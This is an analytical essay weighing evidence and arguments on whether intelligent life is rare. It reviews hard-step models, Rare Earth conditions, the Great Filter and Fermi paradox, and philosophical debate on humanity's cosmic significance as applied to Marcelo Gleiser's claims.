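The dates of the proposed steps seem to fit the model, but they are more evenly spaced than it leads us to expect. Mills and colleagues, who are critics of the model, collected the steps that its supporters propose most often: the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, complex cells, animals and humans. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years and vary by only 0.2 to 0.4 billion, while random points in a window of 5.5 billion years should leave gaps that vary by nearly 0.8 billion. The even spacing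 could be luck, or people drawing up such lists may prefer events that are well spread out.

Snyder-Beattie, Sandberg and colleagues (2021), in *The Timing of Evolutionary Transitions Suggests Intelligent Life is Rare*, assumed the number of transitions and estimated how long each one typically takes. They used up to four (life, complex cells, sex and intelligence) and spread their prior beliefs about these times evenly over orders of magnitude, from the time a bacterium takes to divide up to 10 billion billion years. With three or four transitions, they became more than 99 percent confident that fewer than one Earth-like planet in a hundred would complete them in time. The prior alone gave 73 percent for three transitions and 82 percent for four. The dates of the transitions on Earth raised that confidence by ruling out fast transitions.

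However, we can't tell from the dates whether the transitions are slow or extremely slow. In the three-step version, Snyder-Beattie and colleagues give over 90 percent probability to a success rate below one in a trillion, but this result depends heavily on how long a wait the prior allows. If no transition could take more than 40 billion years on average, there would be a 10 percent chance that more than one planet in ten succeeds. They consider that limit unrealistically low. They may be right, but the case for a higher limit has to come from biochemistry, such as the number of unlikely molecular changes a step requires.

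### Did the steps have to wait?

Carter rejected fast evolution because he could think of no reason for our arrival to have been delayed. Mills and colleagues think geologists can supply such a reason. Earth's atmosphere had almost no oxygen until 2.4 to 2.2 billion years ago, and oxygen stabilised near its present level only about 400 million years ago.

| What needs the oxygen | Minimum, as a share of today's level |
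|---|---|
| Origin of complex cells | 0.001 to 0.4 percent |
| Animals | roughly 0.1 to 1 percent (disputed) |
| Long-term human habitation | 53 to 59 percent |
| Open fires, and so industry based on combustion | about 88 percent |

On these figures, humans could not have lived reliably on Earth during the first 91 percent of its history, no matter how easily evolution produces them. If so, we appeared late in Earth's habitable period because the planet became suitable for humans only late in that period.

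Several of the steps still seem to have happened only once, but Mills and colleagues offer two explanations that don't require them to be improbable. The first successful lineage may have taken all the available space, or changed the environment so that no other lineage could repeat its success. Or there may have been several origins, of which all but one left no trace. For example, an amoeba called *Paulinella* turned a free-living photosynthetic bacterium into a permanent part of itself 90 to 140 million years ago. Biologists had long believed that complex cells had done this only once, in the lineage that led to plants. Only three photosynthetic species of *Paulinella* are known, compared with over 500,000 species of land plants. If a group that small had died out a billion years ago, we would almost certainly have missed it.

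Carter had already considered the point about oxygen. If the rise of oxygen was itself the result of a hard step, waiting for oxygen means waiting for that step. Mills and colleagues answer that once photosynthesis was producing oxygen, the gas was bound to build up, whether that took 100,000 years or hundreds of millions. Much of the disagreement therefore depends on how improbable oxygen-producing photosynthesis was, which nobody knows. Mills and colleagues say they have not refuted the hard-step model, and they concede that a geological version of it would survive if the rise of oxygen was unlikely.

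Snyder-Beattie and colleagues tested a late start of this kind by assuming that two transitions were impossible until oxygen was high enough. This made fast evolution more plausible, but they still found a probability of over 60 percent that success rates were below one in a trillion. That figure depends on the same wide prior as before, so it is a weak answer to Mills and colleagues.

In *Galactic Punctuated Equilibrium*, Ćirković, Vukotić and Dragićević (2009) dispute Carter's assumption that the timescales of biological evolution and of a star's life are fixed and unrelated. A global ice age or a nearby stellar explosion could destroy nearly all life on a planet and restart its evolution. They also cite Livio's argument that a star's ultraviolet light affects how quickly a protective ozone layer forms, which would link the star's lifetime to the pace of life's development on land. Unrelated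 quantities are also sometimes similar. These are good reasons not to treat Carter's coincidence as proof of anything, but they don't show that intelligence is common, and Ćirković and colleagues don't claim that they do.

### The Rare Earth conditions

Peter Ward and Donald Brownlee's *Rare Earth* (2000) makes the planetary half of the case, and Gleiser says in his lecture that they argued it "very convincingly". Some of the conditions he takes from this tradition have held up much better than others.

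The argument that complex life needs a large moon has weakened the most. The moon's gravity keeps Earth's tilt between about 22 and 24.5 degrees, which keeps the seasons steady. Jacques Laskar and colleagues calculated in 1993 that without the moon the tilt could vary from 0 to 85 degrees. But in 2012 Jack Lissauer, Jason Barnes and John Chambers simulated moonless Earths for up to 4 billion years, and the tilt usually stayed within a band 20 to 25 degrees wide for hundreds of millions of years at a time. A moonless Earth's climate would be less steady than ours, but probably steady enough for complex life.

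Plate tectonics helps regulate temperature by burying carbon and returning it to the air through volcanoes. In 2024 Robert Stern and Taras Gerya argued that it also sped up the evolution of complex life. They estimated that at most 0.2 percent of habitable planets have continents, oceans and long-lasting plate tectonics. But they also argue that modern plate tectonics developed only between 1 billion and 540 million years ago. If so, Earth stayed habitable for some 3 billion years without it, and complex cells evolved in that time. Models published by Bradford Foley and Andrew Smye in 2018 also suggest that a planet with a single unbroken shell can keep a temperate climate for 1 to 5 billion years. Animals and technology may still need plate tectonics, but the main evidence for this is that animals and modern plate tectonics appeared at roughly the same time on one planet, Earth.

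It is hard to call a magnetic field a requirement for keeping an atmosphere, though it may still matter in some circumstances. Earth's field deflects charged particles from the sun, and people have long thought that this protects the atmosphere. But Venus has no such field of its own, is closer to the sun, and has an atmosphere about 90 times as heavy as ours. Herbert Gunell and colleagues noted in 2018 that Earth, Venus and Mars are losing gas at similar rates.

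The case for oxygen is much better, since large, active animals need a lot of energy and nobody has found a good substitute for oxygen. Ozone matters because it blocks ultraviolet light that would damage life on land. But sunlight makes ozone out of oxygen, as Gleiser explains in the lecture, so a planet that meets the oxygen condition will largely meet the ozone condition too.

### Why we don't orbit a red dwarf

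Gleiser's remaining condition is a fairly quiet sun. About three-quarters of all stars are red dwarfs, which are smaller and dimmer than the sun, often have violent flares, and can last for trillions of years. In *Solar Hegemony*, Kipping combines the puzzles of why we don't orbit a red dwarf and why we live in the first 0.1 percent of the period in which stars will shine. He finds that the data favour the hypothesis that small stars don't produce observers by a factor of about 1,600 over luck. At his most cautious, he rules out observers around stars below 0.34 solar masses, about two-thirds of all stars, with 95 percent confidence.

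The calculation treats us as a random draw from all observers who will ever live, including any who live trillions of years from now, so it runs into the reference class problem. Kipping also acknowledges that someone could start with a strong preference for a universe where every star has observers, because it would contain more of them, and that this could outweigh the factor of 1,600. Even if he is right, the effect on rarity is modest, since Gleiser's own figures leave about two billion Earth-sized planets around sun-like stars in our galaxy.

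Red dwarfs matter more as a test of the hard-step model. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues calculate that if the chance of success grows as Tⁿ, stars that last a hundred times as long as the sun should have an advantage of 4 to 10 orders of magnitude, depending on the number of steps. Since we don't orbit such a star, they predict that something makes red dwarfs at least 10,000 times less suitable for complex life. Early observations of two planets orbiting the red dwarf TRAPPIST-1 are consistent with their having no atmosphere. But both planets are hotter than Earth, so these observations are weak evidence about the star's more temperate planets.

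### Multiplying the conditions

A list of necessary conditions can quickly make intelligent life look extremely rare. If there are ten independent conditions and one planet in ten meets each, then one planet in 10 billion meets them all. Small changes to these assumptions change the result enormously. Of the 30 billion Earth-sized planets in Gleiser's estimate for our galaxy, about three would meet all ten conditions, but if one planet in five met each condition, about 3,000 would.

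| Necessary conditions | Share of planets meeting each | Planets meeting all of them |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 percent | 3 |
| 10 | 30 percent | about 180,000 |
| 5 | 10 percent | 300,000 |
| 5 | 30 percent | about 73 million |

The moon and the magnetic field may not be necessary, and ozone is not independent of oxygen. For most of the other conditions, nobody has measured the share of planets that qualify, and astronomers can't yet tell how many rocky planets have large moons either. Not every planet that met the conditions would produce intelligent life, so the right-hand column gives upper limits.

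Such lists are also hard to compile reliably, because Earth must have everything that observers need but also has many features that just happen to be there, and we can't tell which are which from one inhabited planet. Scharf (2014), in *Is Earth's Life Unique in the Universe?*, mentions several oddities of our solar system. Its orbits are more circular and more widely spaced than most, and it has no super-Earth, although at least 60 percent of systems do. We could easily invent a reason why each of these was essential.

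Kipping (2026), in *What to make of the Earth's curiously intermediate land fraction?*, shows that we can learn little about one such feature from Earth alone. Land covers 29.2 percent of Earth's surface, and some researchers suspect that observers need a balance of land and sea. He compared the hypotheses that observers are more likely to arise on planets with mostly land, mostly ocean, or an even mix, and a fourth hypothesis that the land fraction makes no difference. The even mix did best, but it beat the no-difference hypothesis by only 1.65 to 1 and the land hypothesis by 2.8 to 1. Earth is strong evidence against the idea that the typical planet with observers is at least 82 percent land. He estimates that we would need about 15 inhabited planets like ours to show convincingly that an even mix is better than mostly ocean.

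## What would follow if intelligent life is rare

The evidence leaves open whether intelligent life is rare. Gleiser mainly wants to show that if it is, humanity matters and should look after its planet. Other writers start from the same premise but draw a conclusion about humanity's chances of survival instead.

### Fermi's question and the Great Filter

In the 2012 lecture, Gleiser repeats the question that the physicist Enrico Fermi asked colleagues in 1950, "Where is everybody?" Our galaxy formed more than 13 billion years ago, long before the sun, so another civilisation could easily have had a head start of a few million years. Crossing the galaxy at a tenth of the speed of light takes one million years. Explorers have therefore had time to visit all of it many times over, yet we see no sign of them. Gleiser ends the lecture with Carl Sagan's saying, "absence of evidence is not evidence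 of absence". That holds only when we wouldn't expect to see evidence anyway. For example, a glance into a room that seems empty can rule out an elephant but not ants.

*The Great Filter*, by the economist Hanson (1998), argues from the conspicuous absence of alien civilisations. It lists nine stages between dead matter and a civilisation that spreads through space, starting with a suitable star system and self-copying molecules. We are at the eighth. As far as we can tell, nothing around the billion trillion stars in our past universe has completed the ninth, so at least one stage must be much harder than it looks. The easier the stages behind us were, the harder the one ahead must be. Hanson calls the combined difficulty of all the stages the Great Filter.

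A toy calculation shows how this works. Let N be the number of suitable planets, p the chance that a planet produces a civilisation at our stage, and q the chance that such a civilisation goes on to become visible across space. The expected number of visible civilisations is

E = N × p × q.

The silence suggests that E is not much above 1. If E were exactly 1, we would see nobody about 37 percent of the time. With Gleiser's figure of 30 billion Earth-sized planets in the galaxy, we get the following limits.

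| Chance of reaching our stage (p) | Civilisations that reach it | Highest q that keeps E at or below 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 30 million | 1 in 30 million |
| 1 in 1 million | 30,000 | 1 in 30,000 |
| 1 in 1 billion | 30 | 1 in 30 |
| 1 in 100 billion | 0.3 | no limit |

In the top row, almost every civilisation like ours fails to go further, and we have no reason to think we would be the exception. In the bottom row, we can't infer anything about our future from the silence, including that we are safe. The right-hand column contains upper limits, and a nuclear war is just as likely in a galaxy where nobody else ever evolved.

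The table also covers only one galaxy. Hanson warns that even if life evolved just once per galaxy, we would still have to explain why nobody has arrived from another one. A trillion galaxies would then contain a trillion civilisations. If they could travel between galaxies and had had time to, q would have to be below about one in a trillion. Rarity in the ordinary sense would therefore fall far short of explaining the whole Filter.

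Gleiser's 2011 essay does not mention the Great Filter. Its case for rarity places the improbable steps in our past, which puts us somewhere in the lower rows and is good news on the Great Filter argument. But Gleiser also says that any other minds would be too remote to matter. If distance hides civilisations from each other, the sky would look empty whether the galaxy held three of them or three million. The silence would then be equally weak evidence that intelligence is rare and that a disaster awaits us. It isn't clear that distance does hide them, though. It rules out conversation, but by the reckoning in Gleiser's lecture it does not rule out settlement.

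### Why Bostrom hopes Mars is lifeless

In *Where Are They?*, the philosopher Bostrom (2008) concludes from Hanson's argument that finding life that arose independently on Mars would be bad news, and worse news the more complex the life was.

Suppose a single step accounts for the whole Filter, and we think it equally likely to be the origin of life, some later stage of evolution, or something in our future. Finding microbes on Mars that arose independently of life on Earth would nearly rule out the origin of life as the Filter, since it would have happened twice around one star. The chance that the Filter lies ahead would then rise from a third to a half. The fossil of a vertebrate-like animal would also rule out most of the later stages, bringing that chance close to 1. Bostrom says this would be the worst news ever to appear on the front page of a newspaper, since it would remove the more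 comforting explanations of the silence.

A future Filter would have to stop nearly every civilisation. Asteroid impacts wouldn't do this, because some civilisations would be lucky. A collapse like the one that ended the Roman Empire wouldn't either, because a delay of a thousand years is trivial when other planets are billions of years older than ours. Even if most civilisations preferred to stay at home, one that preferred to expand could fill the galaxy. Bostrom's main candidate is a technology that virtually every advanced civilisation discovers and that almost always destroys its discoverers.

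One technology probably could not account for most of the Filter. Hanson finds it possible but unlikely that only one world in a million at our stage avoids a devastating war or ecological disaster, and even that would leave most of the Filter unexplained. He guesses that most of it lies in the evolution of life and intelligence, the steps he thinks we understand least. A low q need not mean extinction. Hanson notes that if travel between the stars is effectively impossible, we have a good chance of surviving but little prospect of leaving the solar system at any speed. Finding life on Mars would make a low q more likely, but we would still have to work out whether it meant extinction or confinement to the solar system.

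### How uncertainty can explain an empty sky

Hanson and Bostrom both start from the expectation that so many planets should have produced other intelligent life. Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) argue in *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* that this expectation comes from treating guesses as known values.

They illustrate this with an imaginary galaxy of 100 billion stars, in which nine conditions must all hold for intelligence to arise at a star. Our best guess for the probability of each condition is 0.1. Multiplying these guesses gives one chance in a billion per star, or 100 civilisations on average, and the probability of an empty galaxy is then about 4 in 10^44. If we instead allow each probability to lie anywhere between 0 and 0.2, the average is still 100 civilisations, but the galaxy is empty more than 21 percent of the time. This is because the product is tiny when several of the nine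 probabilities are low, while a minority of very crowded galaxies keeps the average up.

Sandberg and colleagues then did the same with the Drake equation, which estimates the number of detectable civilisations in our galaxy by multiplying seven factors, from the rate of star formation to how long a civilisation stays detectable. They gave each factor a range. The range for the rate at which life begins was by far the widest, with a standard deviation of 50 orders of magnitude. The average result was 27 million civilisations, but the median was 0.32. Before considering the silence, they put the probability that we are alone in the galaxy at 52 percent. They then worked out how much each kind of silence should change that probability.

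| Evidence taken into account | Alone in the galaxy | Alone in the observable universe |
|---|---|---|
| None | 52% | 38% |
| No civilisations found at 1,000 stars | 53% | 39% |
| None within about 60 light years | 57% | 42% |
| No civilisation using most of its galaxy's starlight, among 100,000 galaxies | 66% | 54% |
| Nobody has settled our part of the galaxy | 99.6% | 85% |

We have so far learned almost nothing about how rare intelligent life is from listening for signals. The fact that nobody has settled here is much stronger evidence that it is rare, but only if civilisations can spread between stars and some of them would.

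These results are also relevant to Hanson's worry. Evidence mostly shifts the beliefs we are least sure of, and in this model we are far less sure how often life begins than how long civilisations last. Taking the silence into account lowers the median estimate for the share of planets with life by a factor of 7 to about 10^37, but lowers the median estimate for a civilisation's lifetime by at most a factor of about 2. Sandberg and colleagues conclude that the silence is only very weak evidence that we will soon go extinct.

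The exact percentages depend on that enormous spread, which reflects a judgement about how little we know. When Sandberg and colleagues instead combined, in different ways, the values that other researchers had published for each factor, the chance that we are alone fell to about 30 percent for the galaxy and 10 percent for the observable universe. Those chances are still high enough that finding no sign of other intelligent life wouldn't be much of a surprise.

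Their conclusion does not refute Bostrom's. They say it would no longer hold if our uncertainty about the past steps shrank to less than seven orders of magnitude. For now, we can be fairly relaxed about the silence, but Bostrom is right that finding a second origin of life on Mars would change that. Such a discovery would remove most of the very low estimates for how often life begins, so the silence would be a worse sign for our future.

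### From "rare" to "important"

In 2011 Gleiser wrote that science makes us "a rare accident and thus not pointless". But rarity alone doesn't give something a point. A handful of sand thrown on a table forms a pattern that has almost certainly never existed before and never will again, yet nobody minds losing it.

The philosopher Kahane (2013), in *Our Cosmic Insignificance*, offers a way to repair the argument by separating value from significance. How bad a pain is depends on what it feels like, so it is equally bad in a small universe or a large one. Significance is how much attention a thing deserves, given everything else of value in view. A stain on your suit, for example, matters a little on an ordinary day but not at all when you have just witnessed a tragedy.

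Kahane starts from the premise that beings who can think and feel have value. If they exist only on Earth, he argues, nothing else in the universe has value, so life on Earth is the only thing that matters and we are immensely significant. The size of the universe doesn't make us less significant, since nearly all of it contains nothing to care about.

If a canyon on Mars has value even when nobody sees it, the combined value of the universe's fine canyons, which probably number in the trillions, could far exceed ours. Kahane answers this objection by asking us to imagine God choosing between a lifeless universe full of elaborate chasms and one with dull scenery and sentient creatures. The second seems clearly better, so unseen canyons have either no value or a lesser kind. To get from life on Earth to humans in particular, he also needs the premise that intelligence brings a special value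 that other animals lack, which most people accept but some don't.

Rarity does have a smaller role of its own in his account. The remains of an ancient statue are worth more if few others like it survive. Similarly, Kahane (2016) remarks in *Anybody Out There?* that losing an early copy of *Hamlet* would matter less if Elizabethan England had produced several Shakespeares. In both cases rarity adds to the worth of something we already have reason to value, which it can't do for the sand.

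The repair relies on Kahane's argument, which needs a much stronger premise about the universe than Gleiser's does. If k other worlds have life equal in value to Earth's, Earth holds 1/(k + 1) of the total value. With one civilisation per galaxy and a trillion galaxies, our share is about a trillionth. Such civilisations would be rare by any ordinary standard and too far away to talk to, but their value would count as much as ours. Gleiser's fallback claim, that we are alone for practical purposes, therefore does not support Kahane's argument.

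The problem gets worse if the universe is infinite, because then, as Bostrom points out, there are almost certainly infinitely many intelligent species, however improbable each one is. A reader who commented on Kahane's 2016 post suggested leaving out beings whom we could never affect or detect, even in principle. That would restrict the question to a finite region, but it's hard to see why suffering should stop counting because we can't affect or detect it.

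A fair chance that we are the only intelligent life within reach is already some reason to be careful. Another reader objected that this has no practical consequences because we can never establish that we are alone, but that doesn't seem to follow, since we act on probabilities all the time.

### Should our worth depend on aliens?

If astronomers found that the galaxy was full of civilisations, it would be strange to conclude that human beings had become worth less. The world's population has doubled since the 1970s, and nobody thinks that each person's worth has halved. Kahane largely agrees. He says that our intrinsic value would stay the same, and that only our significance and the extra value that comes from being rare would shrink.

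Gleiser also concludes that in a crowded universe, our extinction would be "no more than a sad footnote". But if value doesn't depend on what else exists, billions of deaths are just as bad whether or not there is other intelligent life. The lives lost would be a smaller share of all the value in a crowded universe, but it is not obvious that this share should guide anyone's choices. A doctor, for example, has no less reason to save a patient because many other people are healthy.

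Kahane's conclusion is more plausible if it is especially valuable that *some* intelligent life exists, beyond the value of each individual. The death of the last minds in the universe would then destroy that special value, while the death of one intelligent species among millions would not. I suspect most people who find his argument moving have this in mind, although he doesn't state it in his basic argument.

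Others doubt that we need cosmic significance at all. Danaher (2013), in *Are we cosmically insignificant?*, agrees with the philosopher Thomas Nagel that scale has little bearing on meaning. In The Irish Times' *Does the scale of the universe make human life pointless?*, the philosopher Nick Hughes accepts that humanity may be significant on the grand scale but recommends remembering what is worthwhile right in front of us. Carroll likewise holds that we create our own purposes. These views are compatible with Kahane's, because he is concerned with how much humanity matters overall, not whether a person's life is worth living. He thinks each of us is insignificant even if humanity is not, because there are so many other people.

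According to a rival account of importance, a thing must have large effects to matter on a large scale. We have no such effects on the universe, so on this account we would be insignificant even if we were alone. Kahane rejects this account in *Importance, Value, and Causal Impact*. His 2013 paper gives the simplest reason, which is that a supernova has enormous effects but doesn't matter if it makes no difference to anything of value.

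### From accident to manifesto

Gleiser has been drawing a moral from the science of rarity for more than a decade. *A Tear at the Edge of Creation* (2010) argues against the hope for a perfectly symmetrical final theory of physics and presents matter and life as products of imperfection. Gleiser's 2012 lecture cites the book for the claim that intelligence is a by-product of accidents, not the goal of evolution, as 150 million years of dinosaurs show. *The Island of Knowledge* (2014) is about the limits of science and compares knowledge to an island whose shoreline with the unknown gets longer as the island grows. That book adds little to the case for rarity, but it fits a caution in the 2011 essay that science is better at finding what exists than at ruling out what doesn't.

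Gleiser develops this idea into a programme in *The Dawn of a Mindful Universe* (2023), which he describes on his website as a manifesto for cultural transformation, not a set of predictions. He asks readers to adopt a "life-centered worldview" and recognise how rare and precious a living planet is.

Reviewers differed over whether this works. Spirituality & Health's *Book Review* (2023) presents the book as an answer to why air and water keep getting dirtier after decades of warnings. *Sacralizing Nature*, in the Los Angeles Review of Books, calls Gleiser a world-renowned thinker and welcomes a book about how the world should be as well as how it is. The summary of Matthew Stanley's review in *Science* highlights the claim that appreciating the rarity of life could improve our climate future. Publishers Weekly, however, judged that Gleiser "comes up short" in an "underwhelming" call for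 humanity to reinvent itself and treat the planet as a sacred realm.

### Would people protect a rare planet?

In the Big Think essay that followed the book, Gleiser gives the reasoning in one line: "We take care of what we judge precious". He cites no studies of how people behave to support it.

Part of Gleiser's case is the historical claim, as Publishers Weekly reports it, that Copernicus's discovery led people to disregard the planet as irrelevant. *Questioning Copernican Mediocrity* (American Scientist, 2017) explains that Copernicus's contemporaries did not think he had demoted humanity, because they regarded the centre of the universe as its lowest and filthiest part. The timing also fits poorly, because people were already damaging nature before Copernicus. Polynesian settlers hunted New Zealand's giant moa to extinction about a century before he published his book.

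The psychological part is more plausible but untested in this case. Researchers could tell one randomly chosen group that planets like Earth are rare and another that they are common, then compare how much each group gives to conservation. Even if the first group gave more, emissions might not fall. Many people already think the Earth is precious but still drive and fly, because one person's restraint makes no noticeable difference to the climate. Calling something rare can also backfire. Collectors pay more for a species as it becomes scarcer, which gives poachers a reason to hunt the last few.

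The practical argument for protecting the planet doesn't depend on intelligent life being rare. We have no way of moving to another star, so we depend on this planet whether there are no others like it or two billion. Rarity might add a reason to avoid extinction in particular. The *American Scientist* article argues that in a universe full of life, some other civilisation may survive even if ours does not, whereas if we are alone for the next hundred generations, protecting the planet becomes more urgent. Kahane likewise calls our possible solitude a burden and a great responsibility. But much of the harm from pollution and climate change falls well short of extinction, and caring about the people and animals who suffer it is reason enough to oppose it.

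The argument from rarity is harder to apply to the whole living planet than to humans. In 2011 Gleiser thought that simple life was probably common and that only complex and intelligent life was rare. That could support protecting whales and forests, if the conditions for complex life are as demanding as he believes, but it gives no such reason to treasure microbes, on which all other life depends. A worldview that values all life for its rarity requires life of any kind to be rare. Gleiser can't show this, since he now says we have no way to measure how common life is.

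Gleiser's statements about the place of humans are also in some tension. In 2011 he called us "unique and uniquely important". In his September 2021 essay for Big Think, he rejected the idea that humans stand at the apex of creation and blamed human exceptionalism for some existential risks. The two positions are compatible if importance means responsibility rather than higher rank. However, in describing Gleiser's 2023 book, the publisher says that we can once again see ourselves as "the center of the universe", because this is where life becomes conscious. If a belief in human exceptionalism did lead us into danger, this message is risky, because readers may take it as permission to put themselves first rather than as a call to look after other species.
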